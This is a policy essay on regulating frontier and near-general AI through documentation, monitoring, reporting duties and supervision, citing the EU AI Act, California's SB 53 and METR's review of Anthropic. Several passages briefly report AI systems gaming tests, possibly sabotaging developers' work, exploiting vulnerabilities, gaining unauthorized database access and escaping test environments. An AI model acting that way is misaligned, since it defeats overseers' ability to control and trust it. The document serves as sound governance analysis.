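# Documentation and capability monitoring in the regulation of AI systems approaching general intelligence

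## What regulators need to know about advanced AI, and why they often do not

In recent years, much of governments' effort to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) has gone into general-purpose models, which write text, produce software, analyse images and do many other tasks without a separate design for each. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. Both laws rely heavily on records, requiring developers of the most capable models to document how they assess and control danger and to give part of that documentation to a public body. The premise is that a regulator cannot scrutinise a system, or prepare for the next one, without detailed records and repeated tests of what systems can do.

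Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a prospective AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Day to day, regulators deal with frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability currently available. The frontier moves whenever someone releases a better model, so the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines it by capability, without a numerical threshold. Several laws set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers can count these operations, but as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers now also improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers, which a count of training operations leaves out.

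A capability is something a model can do, such as finding a flaw in a program. A risk is the chance of harm, weighed by how bad the harm would be. A capability does not by itself determine the risk, since finding a flaw helps both the engineer who repairs it and the thief who exploits it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, treats inferring risk from capability as an unsolved problem, because benchmarks (standardised tests) often miss important capabilities and their scores do not translate readily into levels of risk. Scrutiny means that a developer's claims are examined by someone who can question them, as many people can, and who can also act on the answer.

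### Why AGI is hard to write into a law

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, explains why a statute written to apply to AGI would be a poor way to regulate it. He draws six requirements for a legal definition from EU and US legal principles. The definition must not cover too much or too little. It should be precise, understandable and flexible enough to survive technical change. It should also be practicable, meaning that officials can easily apply it using information they typically have.

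Schuett argues that existing definitions of plain "AI" already fail the first three of these tests. If a law defines AI as a machine that achieves goals in the world, it covers chess programs, which do not need regulating, but not a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because that car does not achieve its goals.

AGI is especially hard to define in law. Schuett considers whether a law could identify it by how it is made, what people use it for, or what it can do. Researchers disagree about which technique would produce AGI, so a law that names a technique may name the wrong one. A system that is general by definition has no particular use for a law to name. The remaining option is capability, but the relevant capability is generality itself, and Schuett doubts that a sufficiently precise definition of it exists. For example, a court applying the phrase "most cognitive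 tasks" would have to decide whether a system qualifies, but the phrase doesn't specify which tasks count, which people the system is compared with, or how often it must succeed.

Although courts regularly interpret vague words, Schuett argues that vagueness comes in degrees and that "AI" is already very vague. Leaving the matter to judges only changes who has to find the precise definition. He would rather have laws name narrower capabilities that could lead to AGI, such as recursive self-improvement, an agent's ability to improve its own performance iteratively. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) describes a similar preference in the work of the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who is sceptical of bans on AI techniques because the techniques serve good and bad ends alike or do not correspond to identifiable harms.

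In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a review that bears on Schuett's example. It covered research inside the AI company Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate and that the use of AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration, though with a lot of uncertainty. Yet Anthropic's researchers were using the models mostly as assistants, and Schuett's wording leaves unclear whether a model that helps its makers build its successor is improving its own performance. The narrower definition still helps, because the dispute is no longer about what intelligence means. It is now about how much of the work the model does, which has to be judged from evidence that the developer holds.

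### What developers know and regulators do not

Regulators of advanced AI face what economists call information asymmetry, in which one party knows much more than the other. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose and how the model did on internal tests, but they disclose only some of this. They have legitimate reasons for withholding information, such as trade secrets and security, but doing so can also conceal, for instance, that they trained on material they had no licence to use. Outsiders cannot simply rebuild the model to find out, since training a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

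*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) examines the same gap in litigation and finds seven sources of it. They include the model, the data, logs of how people use the system after release, and documentation, meaning information that reveals design decisions and what the organisation knew. The paper usefully warns that people argue mostly about access to the model and the data, which alone do not determine how a system behaves.

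*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) collects evidence that the US government is badly short of staff with AI expertise and cannot match private salaries. An agency without that expertise turns to the companies for advice, which is influenced by the companies' interests. For models that a company uses only in-house, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a regulator needs facts such as training compute and capabilities to show that a developer falls under the law, but can compel the developer to disclose them only after showing that it does. New York's RAISE Act partly avoids this problem by requiring large frontier developers to file a statement that identifies them. SB 53 has no comparable register of developers.

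METR's review shows the full extent of the information asymmetry because outsiders, for once, had access to Anthropic's internal research data, which they studied for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they learned of three unreleased models, with training runs completed between July and October 2026. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, METR put the rate of improvement since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A document that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model gave 1.7. Infobae explains that METR's figure was higher because it included the unreleased models. The existence of three stronger models was a more important gap in outsiders' knowledge than the difference between 1.7 and 1.9, which is well inside the confidence interval.

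Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, on the grounds that the details could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean that METR saw evidence that other outsiders still cannot see. They have to take METR's word for what it showed, as METR concedes.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that secrecy is only part of the problem, and that the part that grows with capability is the gap between what systems can do and what their overseers can understand. On this view, publishing documents does not narrow that gap, and a system that can game its tests makes the problem worse. The argument goes beyond today's evidence, but the Anthropic case hints at the same problem, where METR's researchers and Anthropic's own were unsure how to interpret data that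 both could see.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a regulator with perfect access would face a problem of timing. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," and that by the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. By then the regulator lacks power because businesses and habits have grown up around the technology. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes Collingridge and applies his point to AI.

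*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) discusses this alongside the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change. The two are easy to confuse but would need different solutions. A parliament that could legislate overnight would have no pacing problem, but in a technology's early years it still would not know what to put in the law. Bengio and colleagues describe a version for AI, the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for firm evidence can leave people exposed to harm.

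For very capable AI, the late half of the dilemma may be harsher than Collingridge had in mind. *The Closing Window* holds that governments need to recognise the moment for restraint before anyone builds systems that are catastrophically dangerous or that can automate AI research. If that is right, information that regulators get only after such systems exist would be worth much less.

Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. He wanted technologies and decisions that people could easily correct as they learned more, and changes small enough for that learning to keep up. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests two similar ways out. Lawmakers can keep rules flexible and adapt them as understanding improves, or researchers can try to predict early on which futures a technology might bring. Both approaches require a steady supply of facts, which is the basis of the argument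 for putting records first.

Researchers disagree about how much of regulators' ignorance in the early stage is unavoidable. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argue that governments could have made more use of the available evidence. The technologies that surprised them, such as face recognition and faked video, had been in research for well over a decade, and "scaling laws" (regularities in how performance rises with computing power and data) give a rough indication of how capable later models will be. But regulators usually want to know about a particular dangerous ability rather than general performance, and Bengio and colleagues report that developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge when they train a new model.

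This is urgent because AI capabilities are growing quickly. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a given probability. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The Newsroom America article *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months. At that rate, if a bill takes two years to go from first draft to entry into force, the time horizon will double six times in that period, a 64-fold increase.

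These time-horizon estimates are uncertain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The tasks are also mostly ones that a computer can check, and when METR had models design new AI evaluations, which takes judgement, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's own data that horizons on real research work are far shorter than the charts implied and that, at OpenAI, they grew much more slowly between June and October 2026. He may well be right about their length, but he too describes growth within four months, while major legislation typically takes years, according to Bengio and colleagues.

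### Measurement, monitoring and documentation

Regulators can learn about an AI system through measurement, monitoring and documentation. Whittlestone and Clark define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as repeating the same measurement over time to reveal changes. Documentation is the written record of how a developer built, tested, used and safeguarded a model, kept so that others can examine it.

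Their example of face recognition shows the difference. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit that found commercial face-analysis systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM, one of the companies tested, responded by updating its system. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems and again found large disparities. From measurements like these, a regulator can learn whether a system currently works worse for some people than for others.

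A single audit cannot show whether IBM's update reduced the disparity and whether it stayed small in the next version. The regulator needs monitoring to find out, and Whittlestone and Clark accordingly suggest that governments test deployed systems often enough to produce a continuous stream of results. The testing method must also stay the same, because if the testers change the photographs between rounds, a better score may come from easier photographs.

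No number of tests, however, would show whether the company knew about the disparity before it sold the product, whose faces it had used to train the system, or which fixes it had considered and dropped. Regulators need documentation to answer these questions, which matter most when they have to decide whether a fault was an accident or a choice. They also need tests to check the documentation, since only a new measurement can confirm a company's written claim that it fixed the problem.

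Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to examine what was commercially available and did not want them to seek privileged corporate information. That limit was sensible for face recognition in 2021, because the products that mattered were on sale, but it fits frontier models poorly. A government that tested only what it could buy in October 2026 would have missed all three models that METR saw at Anthropic, and could have learned of them only from the company's records or staff.

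### Who does the asking

The main public bodies in this field have different powers. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act and can demand documents from them. California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency, receives the incident reports that SB 53 requires, along with confidential summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests frontier models and studies their safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both the Institute and CAISI rely largely on developers' cooperation for access to models before release.

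METR can question a developer's claims with more skill than most governments, but it cannot provide full scrutiny on its own because it has no public powers to compel an answer or order a change. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes an organisation of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, founded in 2023. Private philanthropies provide most of its funding, and it accepts free computing credits, but not money, from the companies whose models it tests. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR publishes its measurements, carries a notice that for lack of capacity it may measure a model some time after release or skip it. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder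 to measure.

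## The argument that records and monitoring must come first

The argument for making developers keep records before regulating what their systems can do has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Rules for advanced AI should depend on what systems can do.
2. Developers hold most of the knowledge of what their systems can do.
3. That knowledge goes out of date quickly.
4. Therefore, a duty to record and report must exist before rules that depend on capability can work.

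The idea that rules should depend on capability is a policy judgement. For instance, it implies that the law should require more of a developer whose model can help a novice make a biological weapon than of one whose model can only summarise emails, even if both cost the same to train. Some people reject this because they would rather regulate particular uses of AI, or make developers pay for the damage they cause.

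The premises about developers' knowledge are factual. In 2025, academics advising California's governor had to work with evidence that was changing quickly and that developers could choose whether to publish. They released a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in March and the final version in June. In those three months, they wrote, the evidence had grown that models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Much of what they cited came from the companies. In February, Anthropic had reported a substantial probability that its next model might need stronger safeguards against such misuse. In April, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In May, Anthropic said that it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule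 out that the model needed them. The academics knew these things because the companies had chosen to publish them, and two of the three statements came out after the March draft.

Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A *duty* to report is necessary only if developers would not share enough voluntarily and governments could not learn enough by testing models themselves. The reports also have to reach someone who understands them.

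The word "before" is also ambiguous. It can mean that records must exist by the time a capability threshold applies, because no official can enforce the threshold without knowing which models have crossed it. It can also mean that legislators should pass a reporting law, wait for the results, and only then write safety rules. The premises support the first claim, which is fairly modest. The second is much stronger and needs a separate argument about how to act under uncertainty.

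### What governments can monitor from outside

Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Clark, at Anthropic, made an early and detailed case for monitoring. They observed that governments used inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic data to plan roads, but learned about AI mostly by convening experts, which was slow and ad hoc.

They wanted governments to measure how AI systems already in use behave, including whether the systems are biased, unreliable in unfamiliar conditions or open to misuse. They also wanted governments to track research. Officials could count papers to see which fields were attracting attention, follow scores on standard benchmarks, and watch inputs such as computing power, data and funding, which sometimes give earlier warning than the scores do. A government could also pick a domain it cares about, such as medical diagnosis or software that attacks other software,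 and assess how mature the technology is. Where no good measure existed, the government could pay for one. They gave robotics as an example of a hard case, because physical conditions vary so much that results from different laboratories are difficult to compare.

Whittlestone and Clark list six uses for this information:

- testing whether deployed systems comply with regulation, and keep complying as companies update them
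- ranking systems publicly, for example by fairness or energy use, so that companies compete to improve
- giving impact assessments a common standard, which industry might otherwise write for itself
- comparing the strength of different countries' AI research and industry
- directing research money, for example to a field that publishes many papers but makes little progress
- warning early of risks and opportunities

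The argument for putting records first relies mainly on compliance testing and early warning. The other uses relate more to research and industrial policy. Early warning could help a government decide, for example, to put money into defence if monitoring showed that AI for attacking computer systems was developing much faster than AI for defending them. Whittlestone and Clark also worried that a government might set up a measurement body whose results never reached decision-makers. They therefore suggested starting with small pilot projects, each designed for a policy need that some part of government already had.

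They predicted three consequences if governments ignored the proposal. Companies would exploit the lack of monitoring to deploy technology that harmed third parties. The information gap would widen until some deployment took policymakers by surprise, leading to hurried and uninformed laws. And other interests, most likely private companies, would fund measurement schemes that suited their commercial needs.

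The prediction about surprise has held up best. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) report in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The prediction about who would do the measuring was only half right. Outsiders stepped in, but METR, for one, depends mainly on philanthropy. The prediction about harm is difficult to check because governments adopted parts of the idea, for example by founding the UK AI Security Institute, and nobody can observe what would have happened if they had not.

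Whittlestone and Clark would give officials no more information than "a standard customer could expect to get". They allow an exception for national security, where companies might privately share confidential information about emerging threats. In 2021 this limit would have kept relatively little from governments, because developers published a lot. An official could often find out how much computation training a model had taken by reading the paper that described it.

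### Beyond what a customer can see

That changed in 2023, when OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its hardware, its training compute and how the company had built its dataset. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) accepts that companies can have good reasons for such secrecy, but objects that it lets them decide what governments learn. The Institute, a British research body, took its definitions of measurement and monitoring from Whittlestone and Clark but went further than they had. It suggested that the UK government could require some disclosures, for instance on compute, and ask developers to report when they begin large training runs.

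Whittlestone also went beyond her own earlier limit. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone wanted leading developers to send the government "training run reports". These would give the results of all the tests a developer had run on a model, including tests for dangerous abilities such as designing weapons, as well as the amount of computation and the number, type and location of the chips. Developers would submit increasingly complete versions before and during training, and before and after release. Ideally the government would have at least a month's notice before training began and at least a month's notice before release.

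Mulani and Whittlestone give three reasons why the UK government still needed such reports, even though three companies had just promised it early access to their models. The government lacked the staff and expertise to run some of the tests. Some facts about a model can't be learned by using it. And a report can arrive while the model is still in training. This last reason seems the most important for a government that wants to prepare, because early access gives it only the time between the end of training and release.

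Mulani and Whittlestone thought that one policy manager and two experts could run the plan. They kept it voluntary because they feared that compulsory or duplicated requests might reduce the amount and quality of the information developers shared. This is a direct argument against making reporting a duty. But under a voluntary scheme, a developer can withdraw just when it has something awkward to report.

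Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, offered a more detailed design that sets out who should receive each kind of information and could operate voluntarily or under a law. Only governments would see how a developer builds its models, including planned training runs. Governments, other participating developers and independent experts would all see test results, incidents, near misses and safeguards. In biology, for example, only the government would receive the list of papers and laboratory protocols in the training data, while all three groups would learn whether the model could explain how to obtain a dangerous pathogen.

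To encourage companies to take part, Kolt and colleagues propose reciprocity, meaning that developers receive information from others only if they contribute their own. They also suggest that companies could pay a deposit on joining and get it back in instalments as long as they took part in good faith. They admit that it is not always clear how to divide information between what governments see and what competitors see. For example, a technique for making a model follow instructions is a safeguard, but it can also make the model more capable, so a developer could plausibly argue for putting it in either category.

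Under both proposals, a duty to report test results may discourage testing. A developer that runs a rigorous test and finds a dangerous ability has created a document that could embarrass it or be used against it in a lawsuit. If it never runs the test, it has nothing to report. Kolt and colleagues suggest safe harbours, which would protect companies from legal liability arising from what they report, and Mulani and Whittlestone raise a similar idea. This would probably help, but victims might find it harder to sue over a danger that the developer knew about. Alternatively, the law could require developers to run the tests as well as report the results, but then someone would have to decide which tests are good enough.

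Kolt and colleagues also say that collecting reports achieves little if they go to the wrong recipient. A government body needs to be able to keep secrets, understand what it reads, act on it and stay independent, and they describe this combination as a new "muscle" that governments have yet to build.

### The evidence dilemma and "trust but verify"

None of these proposals settles what a government should do while the reports are coming in, so the evidence dilemma remains. Bommasani and colleagues quote the first International AI Safety Report's version of this dilemma, in which a sudden jump in capabilities could make it too late to reduce the risk at all.

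Bommasani and colleagues think AI policy can't wait for randomised trials, as medical policy often can, because the science of testing AI systems is immature. They suggest counting more things as evidence, such as simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with other industries, instead of waiting for observed harm. Their example is that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. They also suggest passing laws whose main purpose is to produce evidence, by requiring developers to publish information, giving outside researchers access and collecting reports of incidents.

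Bommasani and colleagues call their approach "trust but verify". Governments trust developers to a degree because developers have most of the expertise, but they also verify because experts with a financial interest may not pass on what they know. The approach draws on lessons from the tobacco and energy industries. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, which limited consumers' choices and undermined state policies to protect them. Energy companies' internal documents recorded the risks of climate change, which Bommasani and colleagues take as a reason for independent assessment. They say they are not attributing the same motives to AI companies. The argument doesn't depend on bad motives, since an honest developer can also be wrong about its own model.

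California adopted much of this in SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe its measures as "evidence-generating" and contrast it with SB 1047, a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Critics had objected that SB 1047 would create new liability and require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their models. SB 53 leaves companies more room to work out good practice themselves.

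A year later, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report by Ziosi and twelve others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, still describes policymakers as caught between acting too early and acting too late. It does so even though it notes that risks which had been hypothetical were now documented. Models had found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and had gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The report defends SB 53 as a first step that will inform later policies, and says that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

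The main attraction of laws that produce evidence is that they are useful whether the dangers prove large or small. If the dangers are small, developers will have done some unnecessary paperwork, and if they are large, the government will know more about them and have people who understand the subject. This is a good reason to pass such laws early, but a much weaker reason to pass nothing else, because they do little to reduce a danger directly while the evidence accumulates.

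### Supervision as an alternative to waiting

Under trust but verify, a developer reports to an agency, the agency informs the legislature, and the legislature may eventually pass another law. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI that gives his own view, Wills proposes a shorter route from information to action. He wants governments to supervise AI developers much as they supervise banks.

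Wills defines supervision as officials' power to obtain non-public information without first opening an investigation, combined with discretion to act on what they find. A bank supervisor reads internal documents, interviews staff at all levels, looks at new products before they reach the market and demands changes when something seems wrong. For AI, the law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computation, unless the developer accepted supervision. Supervisors would begin with regular reports and help spread good safety practices between companies. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

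Under this approach, one statute creates both the collection of evidence and the power to act, so the evidence doesn't have to be complete before the power exists. The legislature also doesn't have to predict which capability will matter. Wills argues that this suits AI because many of the most serious risks are still speculative, and officials can monitor them without imposing rigid rules. He points to aviation, nuclear power, medicines and environmental protection as fields where governments already supervise companies that know more than they do.

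These comparisons are helpful but incomplete. A bank supervisor can check a bank's capital against a required ratio, but AI has no comparable number, and Bommasani and colleagues describe current evaluation methods as ad hoc. An AI supervisor would therefore rely more on personal judgement, which makes some of the drawbacks Wills lists more serious. Discretion can lead to arbitrary decisions, and companies may not know how to comply. Supervisors who hold companies' secrets also become a target for hackers.

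Regulators may also become too deferential to an industry that could offer them much higher salaries. The pool of qualified people is small. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to California's Office of Emergency Services. These moves show that regulators and developers recruit from the same group, though they are not evidence that anyone has been too deferential.

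### Which rules need a record of capabilities?

A ban, a cap on computation, and strict liability all seem to work without records of capability, so they look like counterexamples to the claim that such records are a prerequisite for regulating AI. Strict liability makes a developer pay for harm that its system causes, even if the developer was careful.

A ban on a specific practice is the clearest counterexample. To enforce a ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, the police need the images and a way to trace them, but not a record of everything the model can do. A ban on building "dangerously capable" AI is different, because someone has to judge which systems are capable enough to be covered. Legislators can avoid that judgment only by choosing a proxy that is easier to measure, usually computation.

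*The Closing Window* describes how an international cap on computation could work. States would prohibit training runs above a certain size, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and check that nobody was using chips for prohibited training. This would require many records of where chips are and what they are running, but an inspector could enforce the cap without knowing what any model can do.

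Choosing the cap is harder because the computation needed for a given level of capability keeps falling. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that better algorithms reduce it by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the cap stayed the same for two years, a model trained just below it could be as capable as one that would have needed 9 to 3,600 times as much computation at the start. The regulator would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict the research that makes training more efficient, as the paper also proposes. In either case, it would need to measure regularly what models below the cap could do. It would also need some evidence about capabilities to know when to impose the cap. For this reason, the paper recommends that governments make developers report capabilities and incidents now, even though its plan for restraint relies on counting computation.

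California is considering a narrower cap that would require both kinds of record. Recommendations Newsom published in November 2026 include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. The state could limit that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

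The quarterly reports would let officials enforce the limit, but not judge when the risk had become unacceptable, which depends on how well the AI systems do the research. Wiblin, who strongly supports the plan, also warns that companies might relabel AI research unless the law defines it carefully. The plan is not yet law, and Xavier Becerra, the incoming governor, did not mention the limit when he named the parts he welcomed.

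Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are less sure that governments should slow AI development at all. If slowing it becomes necessary, they would set thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and give companies that exceed a threshold incentives to move resources to safer work. They believe this will be impossible without preparation now, and transparency is the first of their seven areas for preparation. The argument for early records therefore also appeals to people who are undecided about the rules that would rely on those records.

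Strict liability does not require officials to measure or record a model's capabilities in advance. After someone suffers harm, a court has to establish what happened and whether the developer's system caused it, which requires logs and internal documents that the developer usually holds. If developers bought insurance against such claims, however, their insurers would want to know what the models could do before setting a price. Liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, so it is a poor way to prevent a catastrophe.

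The claim that records and monitoring must come first therefore holds fully for rules that take effect at a certain level of capability, such as a duty to add safeguards once a model can help with weapons. It holds partly for caps on computation, because officials can enforce a cap without a record of capabilities but can't sensibly choose or revise one. It is false for strict liability and for bans on specific practices, which need records of events instead. The claim applies to many current proposals for frontier models because they depend on capability, but "prerequisite for regulating AI" is too broad.

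### Objections of principle

Some critics think that emphasizing evidence helps companies that don't want regulation. Stephen Casper and colleagues argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demands for evidence can become a reason for delay, as they did when the tobacco industry insisted for decades that the science was unsettled. AI developers hold much of the evidence, so a high standard of proof rewards them for not looking for it or not disclosing it.

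Supporters of record-keeping can reply that a reporting duty takes away some of that advantage, and Casper and colleagues favour laws that seek out evidence. But this works only if governments don't use the reporting period as a reason to put off everything else. California shows how long such a delay can last. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His recommendations of November 2026 again call for shutdown plans, and would also let the state order an emergency shutdown. Random Lengths News links them to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Wiblin says that a law passed in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028, more than three years after the veto. Newsom may have been right to want better evidence in 2024, but the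 wait had drawbacks, and Casper's objection is strong against any plan to collect records first and legislate later.

Other critics would regulate the uses of AI rather than the models. They see a model as only a component. The same model can draft a school timetable or screen job applicants, and in their view the danger lies in the screening, which employment regulators already understand. Bommasani and colleagues make a related point about context when they say that a knife on a playground raises different safety questions from a knife in general.

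This is persuasive for hiring, lending and medicine, where an identifiable organisation uses the system and a regulator can inspect it. Even then, regulators may need information about the underlying model. If businesses in ten sectors build on one foundation model, ten regulators would have to ask its developer for much the same facts. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests a central body partly to avoid that duplication. The approach works less well against someone using a model to make a weapon, because that person won't apply for a licence. It also misses models that cause harm during testing, before they have any customers.

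Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to the AGI framing in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, whose effects on society took decades because people and organisations adopted them gradually. If AI follows the same pattern, a model's test scores are a poor guide to its effects, and policymakers who prepare for a sudden arrival of superhuman machines may adopt drastic measures that do more harm than good. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure.

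The argument for records doesn't depend on AGI, however. Its premises would be just as true of a model that was excellent at finding software flaws and poor at everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor also want better evidence about how people use AI and how it fails. Their objection is most useful as advice about what to record, since a government that collected only test scores could badly misjudge how fast AI was changing the economy. Whittlestone and Clark had already listed the spread of AI through different industries as something to measure. But the comparison with electricity doesn't fit the escapes from test environments well, because the models affected outside organisations where no one had adopted them.

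*The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, raises the most serious problem for people who accept all the premises. A government might know exactly what AI systems can do and still be unable to stop anyone from building or running them. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. The leading publicly downloadable models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner can't prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. The paper lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the power to restrain AI and rates five of them, including continued progress in algorithms and the release of a dangerous model, as almost impossible to reverse. It adds that nobody knows where the points of no return are, so even excellent monitoring might not give a clear signal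 in time.

Records can't answer this objection on their own. The paper asks for reports on capabilities, protection for whistleblowers and possibly resident inspectors like those in nuclear power stations. It also asks governments to track AI chips, and delay matters much more there. A few factories currently make nearly all high-end AI chips, and most of those chips sit in relatively few large data centres, so governments can still find them. If the chips spread to many small buyers, or smugglers move them without leaving records, governments may be unable to trace them later, even if they pass a law requiring it. A government that wants to keep the option of restraint therefore has reason to start recording the chips' locations now, without waiting for better tests of what the models can do.

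## The documents developers must write

The documents that AI developers must now write by law mostly describe models rather than chips, and they grew out of a voluntary practice. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues, proposed that anyone who releases a trained model should publish a short document with it. The card would explain who built the model, its intended use, what data they used, and how well it worked for different groups of people. One example card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, listed error rates by age and gender.

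A card like that suits a model built for one task. A general-purpose model has many uses and no single error rate, so developers began to write about what might go wrong. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a "system card" describing the harmful behaviour that testers had drawn out of the model and what the company had done to reduce it. A system card also covers the filters and usage rules around the model. OpenAI kept most technical details secret, so readers learned more about the model's dangers than about how the company had made it.

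Some developers have since written risk reports, which are organized around a danger instead of a model. In its pilot report of October 2025, for example, Anthropic considered whether its models might sabotage the company's work and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required companies to tell the US government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including planned ones. They also had to report the results of adversarial tests and how they protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The state laws that followed rely more on public documents, most of which are due when a developer releases a model.

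### What the EU requires of every provider

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider is a company that places a model on the EU market, and the European Commission says the company's location doesn't matter. *Article 53* of the Act currently requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for public authorities. They must write separate documentation for "downstream providers", the companies that build products on someone else's model, such as a recruitment tool that runs on a large language model. They must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

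Annex XI of the Act sets the minimum contents of the authorities' version. The provider must describe the model's intended tasks, its architecture, the number of parameters, and the main design choices and the reasons for them. It must also explain where the training data came from and how it was selected and filtered, and state how much computation and energy the training used. The downstream version, in Annex XII, mainly covers what the maker of the recruitment tool would need, such as the formats the model accepts and how to connect it to other software. It leaves out computation and energy.

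The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these duties published in July 2025, sets out the requirements in a Model Documentation Form. The form distinguishes between information for downstream providers, for the AI Office and for national authorities, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Under AGORA's text of the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), a provider completes the documentation by the time it releases the model, updates it when the model changes, and keeps old versions until 10 years after the release. Downstream providers who ask for further information should normally get it within 14 days.

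If the recruitment tool turned out in 2030 to have been rejecting older applicants for years, a regulator could use the old versions of the documentation to check what the model's provider had told the tool's maker at the time. But the AI Office receives this documentation only on request, so it must first know that a model is worth asking about, and it may have to learn that from someone else.

Providers of open-source models don't have to write either set of documentation if they publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. They must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk". It makes sense for capabilities, because anyone can download the model and test it, but less sense for the training data, since nobody can work out from the weights how the developer chose the data.

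### The EU's safety framework and model report

Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm, for example to public health, safety or fundamental rights, that arises from the capabilities of the most advanced models. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the extra duties for providers of these models. They must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it. The article does not mention a framework or a model report.

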